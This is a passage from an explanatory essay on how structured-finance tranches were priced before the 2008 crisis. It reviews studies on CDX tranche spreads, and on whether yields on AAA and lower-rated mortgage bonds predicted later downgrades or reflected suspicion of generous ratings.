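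The jumps bring defaults forward, which matters most for the 0–3 percent tranche. If creditors recover 40 percent, one default among 125 companies costs 0.48 percent of the index, which is 16 percent of a tranche 3 percent wide. The buyer of protection then pays the premium on a tranche that is 16 percent smaller, so a seller who expects early defaults needs a higher rate. Collin-Dufresne and colleagues estimated that getting the timing wrong lowered the fair spread on this tranche by about 237 basis points. Both versions of the model have the same expected loss on the index over five years, so understating the spread on the bottom tranche means overstating the spreads on the others.

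The jumps also make more of the default risk specific to individual companies. This risk largely averages out across 125 companies, so total losses cluster more tightly around their expected level. The standard deviation of five-year losses was 1.7 percent of the index in the version with company-specific jumps and 2.9 percent in the version without them. Losses were therefore less likely to reach the senior tranches in the version with jumps.

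| Tranche | Actual spread | Coval and colleagues | Reply, no jumps added | Reply, company jumps | Reply, company jumps and catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–3% | 1,472 | 914 | 1,184 | 1,669 | 1,449 |
| 3–7% | 135 | 267 | 238 | 133 | 113 |
| 7–10% | 37 | 150 | 79 | 21 | 25 |
| 10–15% | 17 | 87 | 31 | 6 | 13 |
| 15–30% | 8 | 28 | 6 | 1 | 8 |
| 30–100% | 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 4 (matched) |

With company jumps alone, the mispricing reverses, and most of the senior tranches pay more than the model requires. To fix this, Collin-Dufresne and colleagues added a catastrophe in which the stock market falls by 87 percent, priced as if it happened less than once in a thousand years. The catastrophe barely changes the model's prices for the options in the data, because the lowest strike was 70 percent of the futures price. But it strongly affects the 30–100 percent tranche, which loses money only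 if losses on the index exceed 30 percent. They set the catastrophe's frequency to reproduce the actual 4-basis-point spread on that tranche and used the model to predict the spreads on the other tranches.

The predictions are much closer to the actual spreads, but the 4 basis points went into the model as an assumption. If investors were charging too little for catastrophe insurance, the model would use that price as if it were correct and carry the error into its predictions for the other senior tranches. Collin-Dufresne and colleagues say they offer no judgement on whether the absolute levels were right. They also re-estimated the frequency of the jumps every week, which makes a good fit easier.

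The 2012 version used a larger set of option prices from Credit Suisse and left a shortfall in some senior tranches that was far smaller than four- or fivefold. The 15–30 percent tranche paid 7 basis points, compared with 12 in the model, and the 10–15 percent tranche paid 14, compared with 18. When Collin-Dufresne and colleagues removed both kinds of added jump from this version, the fair spreads on the 7–10 and 10–15 percent tranches rose to 133 and 89, close to the original estimates of 150 and 87. This is good evidence that the treatment of sudden defaults accounts for most of the disagreement.

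Seo and Wachter (2018), in *Do Rare Events Explain CDX Tranche Spreads?*, priced catastrophe risk with a model in which the probability of economic disaster changes over time. They calibrated it to data from outside the credit market, on consumption and on the extra return that shares earn over safe assets. The model explained the tranche spreads both before and during the crisis. This makes the 4 basis points look less arbitrary, though nobody can observe the probability of a disaster directly.

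Both sides agree that senior tranches concentrate losses in bad times and that their spreads should reflect this. The claim that investors received only a fifth or a quarter of what they should have is much less certain, because it depends on how many defaults result from bad luck at individual companies. If more do than Coval and colleagues assumed, the senior tranches were safer than they calculated, and a spread similar to a company bond's was better compensation than it seemed.

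In *On the relative pricing of long maturity S&P 500 index options*, slides for an October 2010 conference, Collin-Dufresne and colleagues argued that if the investors who set prices had cared only about expected loss, all AAA assets would have paid the same spread. Spreads would also have been close to expected losses and changed about as slowly as ratings do. Market prices instead implied a default rate more than six times the actual rate, and this multiple varied a lot over time.

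This weakens Coval and colleagues' argument less than it first appears, because they suspected that investors priced tranches by looking at the yields on corporate bonds with the same rating. Anyone who did this would have copied the corporate bonds' risk premium, including its rises and falls, without thinking about the tranche itself. Only the differences in spread between AAA assets count against this explanation, and some of those could come from illiquidity or early repayment.

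### From company tranches to mortgage tranches

Coval and colleagues say their reasoning applies to mortgage bonds too. A pool of several thousand home loans has more borrowers than an index of 125 companies, so losses on its senior tranche should be at least as concentrated in bad times. Merrill, Nadauld and Strahan, in *Final Demand for Structured Finance Securities*, attribute the higher yields on highly rated structured bonds to this concentration of risk, which capital rules ignored.

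The numbers are harder to apply to housing risk. Stock options show the price of a dollar paid out after a stock market crash, but house prices can fall while shares are rising. An investor whose wealth was mostly in shares might have wanted only a modest premium for housing risk, but a bank that already owned billions of dollars of mortgages should have wanted a large one.

Investors also had much more information about the company tranches than about subprime CDOs. Dealers quoted prices for the company tranches throughout the day, and most of the 125 underlying swaps traded actively. Collin-Dufresne and colleagues contrast this with the subprime CDO market, which many observers described as opaque, and note that there was little historical data on subprime defaults. Even if traders priced the company tranches perfectly, buyers may have priced subprime bonds much less accurately.

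Disagreement about default probabilities was also a bigger problem for mortgages. For the recession bond from the start of this section, the fair discount rises from 1.25 to 2.5 percent if investors double their estimate of its default probability from 1 to 2 percent. If they keep trusting the rating but the price of a recession dollar doubles from 25 to 50 cents, the discount also rises to 2.5 percent. The bond's price is the same in both cases, but investors doubt the rating only in the first. Coval and colleagues faced this problem with the fall in mortgage bond prices under way as they wrote, and they left open how much of it came from mistaken default probabilities and how much from neglected economic risk.

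### The cost of selling and the risk of early repayment

Trading costs give a rough idea of how much extra yield illiquidity could justify. In *To Disclose or not to Disclose*, Friewald, Jankowitsch and Subrahmanyam (2014) used confidential records of nearly every US trade in structured bonds between May 2011 and October 2012, about 6 million trades. They measured the cost of a round trip (buying a bond and selling it again).

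| Type of bond | Average round-trip cost |
|---|---|
| Mortgage bonds divided into tranches | 97 basis points |
| Other mortgage-backed securities | About 50 |
| Bonds backed by other assets | About 50 |
| Contracts for future delivery of mortgage bonds | 4 |

Buying and selling US company bonds also cost around 50 basis points, so a mortgage tranche cost about 47 basis points more to buy and sell. An investor who expected to sell after five years would need about 9 basis points of extra yield a year to make up for this, and one who expected to sell after a year would need all 47. An insurer that planned to hold the bond until the loans were repaid would need very little. If long-term holders set the price, illiquidity might explain a premium of several basis points, but probably not 25.

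This estimate is only approximate for the years before 2008, since trading costs could have been quite different during the boom. The sample also includes bonds with government-linked guarantees, which Friewald and colleagues found were cheaper to trade, so the average may understate the cost for the unguaranteed tranches that matter here. An 18-month average also doesn't capture the extra compensation investors might want for the possibility that buyers disappear in a crisis.

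Illiquidity is also hard to separate from doubt. Friewald and colleagues found that bonds with lower credit risk tended to be more liquid. A dealer who suspects that a AAA bond is worse than its rating will offer less for it, which makes the bond more expensive to trade. A researcher who then subtracts an illiquidity premium from the bond's yield will also remove some of the extra yield caused by doubt.

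The cost of early repayment depends mainly on whether the bond pays a fixed or a floating rate. Suppose an investor pays $100 for a mortgage bond that yields a fixed 6 percent and expects to hold it for five years. After two years interest rates fall to 5 percent, the homeowners refinance, and the investor has to reinvest the money at the lower rate. The investor then earns $1 a year less for three years than on an ordinary company bond, which would have kept paying 6 percent. If the chance of this is one in four, the expected cost is 75 cents, or about 15 basis points a year over the five years. If interest rates rise instead, the homeowners keep their cheap loans and the investor earns a below-market yield for longer than expected, which adds to the cost.

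A floating-rate bond avoids most of this, because its interest falls with market rates whether or not anyone refinances. Suppose the bond pays LIBOR plus 20 basis points, and after two years the investor can replace it only with one that pays LIBOR plus 10. The investor then loses 10 basis points a year for three years. With the same one-in-four chance, the expected cost is about 1.5 basis points a year. The AAA tranches of the GSAMP subprime deal paid a mark-up over LIBOR, so early repayment is a weak explanation for their spreads. It is a much better explanation for fixed-rate bonds, including the government-backed mortgage bonds that Boyarchenko and colleagues studied.

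Early repayment can also make a AAA tranche safer. In the $100 million deal from the first section, the AAA bonds were worth $80 million. Suppose borrowers repay $40 million of loans and the trust passes all of it to the AAA holders, as many deals required in their early years. That leaves $40 million of AAA bonds backed by $60 million of loans, and subordination rises from 20 to 33 percent. The remaining borrowers may be the ones who couldn't refinance, which would offset some of the benefit.

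### How much doubt a spread can reveal

The highest-paying AAA tranche in the GSAMP deal had a spread of 24 basis points over LIBOR. Three buyers with very different opinions of the rating could have accepted this spread. Suppose that a default would cost each of them half their investment.

| Buyer | Pay for other risks | Expected loss a year | Implied chance of default a year |
|---|---|---|---|
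| Trusts the rating | 23 basis points | 1 basis point | 0.02% |
| Has some doubts | 18 basis points | 6 basis points | 0.12% |
| Has strong doubts and wants no pay for other risks | Nothing | 24 basis points | 0.48% |

The second buyer wants 9 basis points for illiquidity and, as with the recession bond, a spread of 2.5 times the expected loss. The third buyer's estimate of the tranche's default probability is 24 times the first buyer's, yet both would pay the same price. Comparing the tranche with a AAA company bond would help only if we knew how much of the difference in yield came from recession risk, trading costs and early repayment, and the estimates of all three are too rough for that.

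The spread limits how much doubt a buyer could have had. Someone who expected the tranche to default at a rate of 1 percent a year would have expected to lose 50 basis points a year in return for a spread of 24. They would have had no reason to buy it unless it offered some other benefit, such as a lower capital requirement. The limit is slightly higher in practice because LIBOR is above the riskless rate. A small premium is therefore fairly good evidence that buyers didn't expect heavy losses, but poor evidence that they had mild doubts.

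A yield premium over company bonds is also evidence that investors did not treat all AAA bonds as interchangeable. Comparing mortgage bonds with each other can rule out more of the other explanations. Two AAA tranches of similar size and expected life, issued in the same month and backed by the same type of loan, should have similar trading costs and similar exposure to recessions and early repayment. If one yields 10 basis points more, doubt about its rating becomes a much more plausible explanation.

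## Testing whether yields predicted losses among bonds with the same rating

If investors could tell strong AAA mortgage bonds from weak ones, the bonds with higher yields at issue should have performed worse later. Among US bonds rated below AAA, yields predicted which ones would perform poorly. Among AAA bonds, whether yields predicted performance depends heavily on when the bonds were issued and when the researcher stops counting downgrades.

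### The regression

Suppose 100 AAA bonds pay a spread of 20 basis points and agencies later downgrade 10 of them, while 100 BBB bonds pay 150 basis points and agencies downgrade 60. Across all 200 bonds, higher yields go with more downgrades, but investors could have produced this pattern by setting yields from ratings alone. Now suppose half the AAA bonds pay 15 basis points and the other half pay 25. If agencies downgrade five bonds in each half, the yields add no information to the rating. If they downgrade two of the 15-point bonds and eight of the 25-point bonds, the yields contain information that the rating lacks.

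Researchers usually make this comparison with a logit regression:

Pr(downgrade) = F(α + β × spread + rating + γ₁ × life + γ₂ × life² + date)

Here "spread" is the bond's spread at issue and "life" is its expected average life. "Rating" and "date" are sets of indicators that give each grade and each period of issue its own starting level. The function F(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) turns any number into a probability. Because of the rating indicators, β depends only on comparisons between bonds with the same grade. The equation includes average life because long bonds tend to pay different spreads from short ones and have more time to be downgraded. Defaults or losses can replace downgrades as the outcome.

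A positive β means that, among bonds with the same rating, buyers received higher yields on those that later did worse. This doesn't prove that buyers charged enough for the risk, or that they thought the agency was wrong, since bonds with the same rating can differ in risk.

A β of zero is harder to interpret, because investors may have relied on the rating alone, or they may have looked further and seen differences too small to affect the price. The measured spread may also contain so much compensation for other things that it obscures the part due to credit risk. A negative β would mean that investors accepted lower yields on the bonds that did worse.

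### American bonds below AAA

In *Essays on Securitization and the Resolution of Financial Distress*, Adelino (2010) ran this regression on 67,412 tranches from 5,712 US home-loan deals, about 80 percent of the market from 2003 to 2007. A downgrade meant a fall of at least one full class, such as from AA to A, by the end of September 2008. The data didn't record missed payments, so Adelino counted a fall to CC or lower as a default. The regression also included indicators for bond type, such as fixed or floating rate, to control for some of the differences in early-repayment risk.

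Deals with AAA tranches had an average of 6.7 of them, and some would often take losses before others. These lower-ranking tranches paid higher yields and were more likely to lose their rating, simply because of the terms of the deal. The tests by rating include only the lowest-ranking AAA tranche in each loan pool, to avoid mistaking this pattern for investor foresight.

| Original rating | Tranches | Share that agencies downgraded | Rise in downgrade probability per 100 basis points of spread | Standard error |
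|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAA | 11,752 | 19.5% | 0.09 points | 0.78 |
| AA | 9,633 | 48.4% | 6.29 points | 1.62 |
| A | 8,843 | 60.7% | 5.59 points | 1.15 |
| BBB | 9,662 | 68.7% | 5.26 points | 0.58 |
| BB | 1,154 | 84.9% | 5.12 points | 1.09 |

Below AAA, the relationship is clear at every grade but not very strong. Moving from the 25th to the 75th percentile of BBB spreads raised the probabilities of downgrade and default by 6.3 percentage points each. The effect on default is proportionally larger because only about a quarter of BBB bonds defaulted by this definition, while more than two-thirds were downgraded.

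Adelino also tested whether yields or ratings were the better guide to later downgrades when the two disagreed. Some A bonds paid more at issue than BBB bonds sold in the same quarter. The test compared A bonds with high spreads to BBB bonds with low ones, so yields and ratings always ranked them in opposite order. Agencies later downgraded the A bonds more often than the BBB bonds. The difference was 11 percentage points, or 4 after controlling for the bonds' other features, and it grew to between 16 and 26 points where yields differed most from the order implied by ratings. Between AAA and AA bonds, ratings were generally the better guide, though AAA bonds did worse in the most extreme comparison. The test favours yields somewhat, because it selects bonds with extreme spreads but ratings only one class apart.

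Losses are a more natural outcome to test than downgrades. He, Qian and Strahan (2016) found in *Does the Market Understand Rating Shopping?* that, outside AAA, losses were higher on tranches with only one rating than on those with several. Yields predicted losses only on the single-rated tranches, where ratings explained less of the losses. They took this as a sign of rating shopping. Investors can't see the opinions an arranger left unpublished, but they may suspect they exist and study the loans themselves.

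When all the agencies publish ratings for a bond, those ratings together contain more information, so yields have less to add. The fact that yields did not predict losses among multi-rated bonds is therefore poor evidence that their buyers were careless. But it fits poorly with Adelino's results, since 78 percent of the tranches in that sample had ratings from more than one agency. Either the single-rated bonds account for much of the relationship in that sample, or yields predicted downgrades better than losses.

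Yields could predict losses among bonds with the same rating and still follow ratings too closely. In *Credit Ratings and Security Prices in the Subprime MBS Market*, Ashcraft, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues (2011) found that the part of a rating not explained by detailed information about the bonds and the underlying loans had a large effect on prices but much less power to predict defaults. They concluded, on what they called preliminary evidence, that prices were too sensitive to ratings.

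For example, suppose two bonds look identical on every available measure except that one is rated A and the other BBB. The BBB bond yields 82 basis points more, the average gap between these grades in Adelino's sample. If the two kinds of bond default about equally often, buyers have accepted a lower yield on the A bond for a rating difference that meant little. The same buyers might have added 20 basis points for a bad pool when a full analysis would have justified 100. Yields would then rank bonds correctly within each grade, even though buyers gave the rating too much weight.

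### Does the AAA result hold up?

The estimate for AAA bonds in the table looks like a precise zero. Its 95 percent confidence interval runs from about −1.4 to 1.6 percentage points, far below the estimate for AA bonds. But it is an average over groups of bonds that behaved very differently:

| Lowest-ranking AAA tranches | Share that agencies downgraded by September 2008 | Rise in downgrade probability per 100 basis points of spread |
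|---|---|---|
| Issued in 2003 | 6% | −4.6 points |
| Issued in 2004 | 4% | −7.6 points |
| Issued in 2005 | 10% | 4.4 points |
| Issued in 2006 | 43% | 18.2 points |
| Issued in 2007 | 44% | 12.1 points |
| Fixed-rate, all years | 16% | 7.3 points |
| Floating-rate, all years | 26% | No significant effect |
| Largest quarter of deals, all years | 24% | 5.4 points |

Every estimate in this table except the floating-rate one is statistically significant. The bonds from 2005 to 2007, which matter most here, show the positive relationship we would expect if investors had some idea which AAA bonds were weak. The negative results for 2003 and 2004 offset this relationship in the full sample. Spreads of all grades also varied more in those two years, which gives those years more weight in the regression.

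Adelino gave these results little weight because they were not consistent across dates. Among AAA bonds issued in 2006, those with higher spreads were significantly less likely to have been downgraded by the end of March 2008. By the end of June there was no clear relationship, and by the end of September the relationship was strongly positive. The yields at issuance were the same throughout, so the result depends on the order in which the agencies downgraded the bonds.

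The result for large deals makes sense because studying a pool of loans takes about the same effort however much of the bond an investor can buy, so the work is more worthwhile when more of the bond is for sale. AAA yields had no significant predictive power in the other three size groups.

A similar argument may explain why yields on junior tranches predicted losses better. Take the $100 million deal from the first section, with $20 million of bonds beneath the AAA class. Suppose a careful pool loses $5 million in normal times and $15 million in a slump, a reckless pool loses $15 million and $25 million, and a slump has a 5 percent probability. The holders of the BBB and B bonds should expect to lose $9.75 million more on the reckless pool. The AAA holders should expect to lose only $250,000 more, because they lose money only when the pool is reckless and there is a slump. It therefore makes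 sense for the BBB and B holders, but not the AAA holders, to pay $1 million to find out which pool is which. Adelino set out a more general model in which senior investors can rationally stay ignorant.

Even a AAA buyer who knew which pool held the reckless loans would have needed little extra yield to buy its bonds. A loss of $250,000 on $80 million of bonds over five years is about 6 basis points a year, not counting any premium for losses that occur in a slump.

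### European AAA bonds

*The predictive strength of MBS yield spreads during asset bubbles* (Deku, Kara and Semeyutin, 2020) found a much stronger relationship among AAA bonds. It covered 4,203 mortgage tranches issued in twelve western European countries between 1999 and June 2007. All paid a floating rate and sold at face value, so the spread was the mark-up over Euribor, the euro equivalent of LIBOR. The paper tested whether spreads predicted a downgrade of any size, by any of the three main agencies, up to the end of 2014.

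For AAA bonds issued between 2005 and June 2007, each extra basis point of spread raised the odds of a downgrade by 12.2 percent. The odds are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. Agencies downgraded 35.2 percent of the AAA bonds, so the odds were 0.54. Raising them by 12.2 percent gives odds of 0.61 and a probability of 37.9 percent, an increase of almost 3 percentage points. Before 2005 the effect was 0.5 percent per basis point, too small to distinguish from zero. The paper sometimes describes the spread as a logarithm, but the standard errors are far too small for that, and Deku and colleagues interpret their own results in basis points.

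They repeated the test with each country's house-price bubbles in place of the years 2005–2007. Each extra basis point of spread raised the odds of a AAA downgrade by 13.0 percent during a bubble and 0.4 percent outside one. Higher spreads also predicted larger downgrades among AAA bonds. Several machine-learning methods broadly confirmed that spreads had predictive power, but they used the same bonds and outcomes, so any problems with the data would affect them too.

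The claim that prediction was strongest among AAA bonds depends on measuring it per basis point. For investment-grade bonds below AAA, the paper's coefficients imply that the odds rose by about 3.3 percent per basis point during the boom. But the average spread was 18 basis points for AAA bonds and about 66 for these lower-rated ones, so one basis point was a much larger proportional change for a AAA bond. For a spread 10 percent above the group's average, the odds rise by about 23 percent for AAA bonds and 24 percent for the others. This calculation is approximate because it uses average spreads for the whole period, but it suggests that European investors were about equally good at telling riskier bonds from safer ones in both groups.

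### Why the AAA results conflict

The two studies differ in almost every respect that could affect the result:

| | Adelino | Deku and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Market | United States | Twelve European countries |
| Years of issue | 2003–2007 | 1999–June 2007 |
| Interest rate | Fixed and floating | Floating only |
| Last date for downgrades | September 2008 | December 2014 |
| What counted as a downgrade | A fall of a full class in the average rating | A cut of any size by any agency |
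| Share of AAA bonds downgraded | 19.5% | 35.2% |

The two studies disagree less when we compare bonds from the same years. Neither found that AAA spreads reliably identified the weaker bonds before 2005. By the last date in each sample, both found that spreads did so for bonds issued during the boom. The remaining disagreement is mostly about floating-rate bonds, which show no significant relationship in the US data.

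Another likely reason is the amount of noise in the spreads. AAA spreads might seem too similar to one another to predict anything, but in the US sample they had a standard deviation of 76 basis points, compared with 46 for AA bonds. Much of that variation came from differences in early-repayment risk and other contract terms. Suppose that, after allowing for the controls, differences in credit risk gave AAA spreads a standard deviation of 5 basis points and everything else gave them one of 50. In an ordinary linear regression, the estimated effect would then shrink to this fraction of the true one:

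5² / (5² + 50²) = 0.01

A true effect ten times as large as the one for AA bonds would produce an estimate of about 0.6 percentage points per 100 basis points, well within the confidence interval around the AAA estimate. The small standard error doesn't rule out such an effect, because noise of this kind biases the estimate without making its standard error large.

Adelino tried two ways to address possible measurement error in AAA spreads. The first used only floating-rate bonds and their quoted mark-up, which avoids converting between fixed and floating rates. The second used only the part of each AAA spread that moved with the spreads on the AA, A and BBB tranches of the same deal, since most of the noise in the AAA spread should not affect those tranches. Neither gave AAA spreads consistent predictive power, which makes simple measurement error a less convincing explanation, though the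 second method fails if the error affects a whole deal.

Downgrades also appear to have been less closely tied to mortgage losses in Europe than in the United States. In the US sample, the share of bonds downgraded rose steadily from AAA to BB. In Europe, agencies downgraded 35.2 percent of AAA bonds and 36.3 percent of BBB bonds. If bad mortgages had been the cause, the BBB share should have been much higher, because BBB holders take losses before AAA holders do. Deku and colleagues cite a default rate of 0.95 percent for European structured finance between 2007 and 2010, compared with 7.7 percent in the United States.

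Many of the European downgrades may have had more to do with banks than with homeowners. A deal often relies on a bank to provide an interest-rate swap or hold its cash. If the bank's rating falls from AA to A, the bank may no longer be strong enough to support a AAA bond, though it could still support a BBB one. The period up to 2014 also includes the euro-area debt crisis, when agencies downgraded several governments and many banks.

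The main European regression has indicators for rating and year of issue but none for country. If bonds from one country paid higher spreads, and agencies later downgraded that country's banks, this would count as a successful prediction about individual bonds, even though investors might have correctly worried about the country while knowing nothing about the loans. The European result is therefore weaker evidence that investors understood the mortgages. This also makes the US result for AAA bonds weaker evidence of ignorance than it first appears.

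Tests of whether yields predicted actual losses have even fewer bad outcomes to study among AAA bonds. Suppose the expected loss on the $100 million pool rises from $5 million to $15 million. Agencies might well downgrade the AAA bonds because their protection has shrunk, but the holders would still get all their money back. Investors who cared only about repayment would have had little reason to demand different yields on two such bonds. By September 2008, fewer than 1 percent of the AAA tranches in Adelino's default test had fallen to CC or lower.

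The number of ratings a bond has can't identify suspicious AAA bonds as it can at lower grades. In the study by He and colleagues, 93 percent of AAA tranches had two or three ratings, and these agreed 97 percent of the time. The researchers suggest that agencies were catering to investors who could not buy a tranche unless it had several AAA ratings. Agencies could also honestly agree if arrangers who need several ratings provide enough subordination to satisfy the strictest agency.

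### Senior buyers or undocumented loans?

AAA investors could have missed differences between deals only if there were differences to find. *MBS Ratings and the Mortgage Credit Boom* (Ashcraft, Goldsmith-Pinkham and Vickery, 2010) examined subprime and Alt-A deals issued from 2001 to 2007. Alt-A loans were between prime and subprime in quality. Riskier pools had a smaller share of highly rated bonds, so ratings contained useful information. But among deals with the same initial ratings, those with visibly riskier loans did worse, as did those with many loans whose borrowers had not fully documented their income. An investor with data on the loans could therefore have improved on the rating.

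Echeverry Pérez (2017), in *Essays in Real Estate Finance and Behavioral Economics*, argues that missing documents were a bigger obstacle than unsophisticated AAA buyers. The study tests whether the prices of 35,692 US tranches issued before June 2005 predicted downgrades by December 2009. It uses the implied correlation, which is how closely linked investors must have thought the loans' defaults were, rather than using the yield directly.

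The pair of $1 bonds from the first section, each with a 10 percent chance of default, shows how this works. With a correlation of ρ between the defaults, the probability that both bonds default and the senior claim fails is:

0.10² + ρ × 0.10 × 0.90 = 0.01 + 0.09ρ

Suppose the senior claim sells for 95 cents, interest rates are zero and buyers want no risk premium. Buyers must then think it has a 5 percent chance of failing, which implies a correlation of 0.44. The junior claim, which fails if either bond defaults, should sell for 85 cents. If buyers had assumed no correlation, the senior claim would have sold for 99 cents and the junior claim for 81. A higher correlation lowers the value of the senior claim and raises that of the junior one. Echeverry Pérez applied the same idea to whole mortgage pools, using the Gaussian copula, then the standard model for valuing CDOs.

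The study also scored each deal on how well its loans were documented. Full documentation counted as 1, alternative documentation as 0.3, partial documentation as 0.1 and no documentation as 0. Junior investors kept an advantage in predicting downgrades only in deals with an intermediate amount of documentation. In poorly documented and well-documented deals, the correlations implied by junior prices predicted downgrades no better than those implied by AAA prices.

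This is a good objection to the idea that AAA buyers were always the less informed group. It is weaker evidence about how buyers responded to documentation, because an implied correlation combines a bond's price with its subordination. When Echeverry Pérez looked at the two separately, a low price predicted a downgrade about equally well at every level of documentation. Subordination predicted downgrades only in well-documented deals, and arrangers and rating agencies decided how much subordination a deal had. The documentation result may reflect their bad decisions about subordination more than bad pricing by investors.

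The implied correlation also depends on the default probability assumed in the model. If buyers of the $1 bonds thought each had a 20 percent chance of default, the same 95-cent price would imply a correlation of only 0.06. Echeverry Pérez based the default probabilities on how often loans of each type eventually ended in liquidation, including loans made after June 2005, which no buyer in 2004 could have known. The sample also ends before the worst years of lending, so it can't show whether the pattern continued for bonds issued in 2006.

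### One crash and the agencies' own verdicts

All these tests depend on a single collapse in house prices, so the losses on different bonds are not independent evidence. Suppose investors in 2005 had worried about two disasters, a fall in Californian house prices and mass unemployment in Ohio, and had demanded an extra 10 basis points of yield on bonds exposed to either. If only the first happened, half of the higher-yielding bonds would do badly and half would be fine, and β would understate how carefully they had thought about risk. If investors had demanded extra yield only on the Californian bonds, perhaps because those were harder to sell, β would overstate their foresight.

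Both Adelino and Deku and colleagues adjust their standard errors because tranches of the same deal tend to fail together, but the standard errors don't fully reflect that different deals were also exposed to the same fall in house prices. Adelino acknowledges having to assume that investors should have regarded a national fall in prices as a serious risk, and that AAA bonds differed in their exposure to it. The results below AAA offer some support for the first assumption, since yields on those bonds did predict which ones suffered most.

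A simple count of downgrades is also less useful after a severe shock. *When AAA Satisfies Nothing* (2026) cites the US Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's estimate that Moody's eventually downgraded about 83 percent of the mortgage tranches to which it had given its top rating in 2006. When so many bonds are downgraded, the test can separate the few survivors from the rest but can't distinguish a bond that slipped to AA from one that lost most of its value. The size of the downgrade or the amount lost would be a better outcome to test against.

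A test that uses downgrades also relies on the agencies to judge their own earlier ratings. If an agency was slow to admit mistakes on certain deals, investors who had demanded higher yields on those deals would look wrong. Agencies may also have watched market yields. If analysts reviewed bonds with unusually high yields first, those bonds would have been downgraded sooner even if they were no worse than others.

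Yields can also be tested against later prices. In their 2011 paper, He and colleagues measured how far prices had fallen by April 2009. Controlling for the initial yield slightly reduced the difference in price falls between bonds from large and small issuers, so yields at issue had captured a small part of that difference. But prices in April 2009 also reflected a shortage of buyers and the rating agencies' own decisions. Ammer and Clinton, in *Good News Is No News?*, examined more than 1,300 rating changes on US asset-backed bonds and found that prices tended to fall when an agency announced a downgrade. Prices had fallen somewhat beforehand, but investors anticipated less of the bad news than they did with company bonds.

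The explanatory variables can also depend on hindsight. Deku and colleagues classified a country as having a housing bubble when its ratio of house prices to rents was at least 20 percent above the long-term average, which they calculated from data running to 2016. A later crash lowers that average and makes the earlier boom look more extreme. An investor in 2005 had data only up to that point, so the finding that yields were more predictive in bubble years doesn't establish that buyers knew they were in a bubble.

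## Testing whether investors charged for visible signs of a generous rating

Researchers can also look at which features of a bond led investors to demand a higher yield on the day of sale. The results depend less on how the crash later unfolded. Suppose two BBB bonds are sold in the same month. Three agencies have published ratings for the first bond, but only one has for the second. If the second bond pays a higher yield, its buyers may have suspected rating shopping.

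A visible sign of a generous rating is worth charging for only if bonds with that sign perform worse on average, so researchers need to test both later performance and yields at issue. If the bonds performed worse but paid no more, buyers missed the warning or ignored it. Where yields were higher without worse performance, buyers may have been charging for something else, such as illiquidity.

American investors charged more for bonds from large issuers in the boom, for missing ratings and for several signs that a lender had little to lose. They apparently did not charge more for complicated deals or for false information about the loans.

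### Bonds from the largest issuers

An agency that upset a small issuer lost little business. But the ten largest issuers sold between 55 and 68 percent of US mortgage deals each year from 2000 to 2006, so an agency had a strong reason to keep each of them happy. He and colleagues tested in their 2011 paper whether large issuers got easier ratings and whether buyers noticed. They ran one regression for each stage in a bond's life:

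- AAA share of the deal = β₁S + γ₁(S × H) + controls
- Log of yield spread = β₂S + γ₂(S × H) + rating + subordination + controls
- Price change to April 2009 = β₃S + γ₃(S × H) + rating + subordination + log of yield spread + controls

S is the issuer's share of all deals sold in the previous year. H measures how busy the market was and rises from 0.05 in 2000 to 0.25 in 2006. If γ₂ is positive, buyers charged large issuers more in busy years than in quiet ones. The controls include the year of issue, the bond's expected life and the location of the loans.

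In the first regression, an issuer with a tenth of the market had about 1.5 to 2 percentage points more of each deal rated AAA than a tiny issuer. This difference disappeared when He and colleagues compared each issuer only with itself in other years, but that test is weak because the same firms dominated the market throughout.

For yields on AAA bonds, they estimated β₂ at −1.23 and γ₂ at 9.90. The effect for an issuer with a tenth of the market in 2006 was:

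0.10 × (−1.23 + 9.90 × 0.25) = 0.12

The regression uses logarithms, so its result means that a large issuer paid a spread about 13 percent higher than a tiny issuer did. For lower-rated bonds, the figure was about 10 percent. Comparing each issuer with itself changed the figures to roughly 10 and 17 percent, respectively. Large and small issuers paid similar spreads in the quieter years. The sample stops at the end of 2006, so the panic of 2007 can't explain the difference.

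He and colleagues apply these percentages to the average spread on tranches of all ratings and get an extra 15 to 19 basis points, which is far too much for a typical floating-rate AAA bond. In the $100 million deal from the first section, the AAA bonds have a spread of 20 basis points, and 13 percent of that is 2.6 basis points, or about $21,000 a year on $80 million of bonds. The BBB bonds have a spread of 150 basis points, and 10 percent of that is 15 basis points, or $15,000 a year on $10 million.

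The third regression suggests that buyers had reason to be cautious. By April 2009, the prices of boom-year AAA bonds from large issuers had fallen about 10 percentage points more than those of similar bonds from small issuers. For lower-rated bonds, the difference was about 11 points. Only the lower-rated result held up when He and colleagues compared bonds from the same issuer.

It is less clear what worried the buyers. The effect of issuer size on yields barely changed when He and colleagues controlled for subordination, so the main concern was probably not that agencies let large issuers sell bonds with too little of it. Easier subordination alone would also not have been worth the higher yields to an arranger. Moving $2 million from the BBB class to the AAA class saves the arranger 130 basis points on that amount, or $26,000 a year, but if spreads on the AAA, BBB and B bonds rise by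 13, 10 and 10 percent, the arranger pays an extra $76,000.

He and colleagues concluded that large issuers were putting worse loans into their deals. They controlled for where the loans were, but not for the borrowers' credit scores or the size of the loans relative to the value of the houses, both of which buyers could find in the prospectus. Some buyers may have suspected that agencies favoured their best customers, while others may have just read those figures and disliked the loans. Both groups would have looked beyond the rating, but only the first would have doubted the agency's independence.

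Banks and thrifts also had a strong incentive to sell as many loans as possible after July 2004, when US regulators exempted them from an accounting rule that had kept most securitized assets on their balance sheets. The AAA bonds they issued after the exemption paid spreads 10 to 15 percent higher than AAA bonds from less regulated issuers.

### Missing ratings and split ratings

About a fifth of the tranches in the same sample had one rating, two-thirds had two and the rest had three. Among lower-rated tranches, spreads were 7 to 9 percent higher on those with one rating than on those with three, depending on the estimate, and 4 to 5 percent higher on those with two. We would expect this pattern if buyers suspected rating shopping, and it fits the later finding that single-rated tranches below AAA suffered larger losses.

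Buyers also wanted more yield when agencies published different ratings for the same tranche. These tranches paid spreads about 10 percent higher than tranches with the same average rating on which the agencies agreed. Buyers could have wanted this extra yield even if they trusted the agencies, because spreads rise faster at lower grades. Suppose A bonds pay spreads of 70 basis points, BBB bonds pay 150 and bonds rated halfway between them pay 100. A buyer who thinks a split-rated bond is equally likely to deserve an A or a BBB will want the average of 70 and 150, which is 110, or 10 percent more than the halfway bonds pay.

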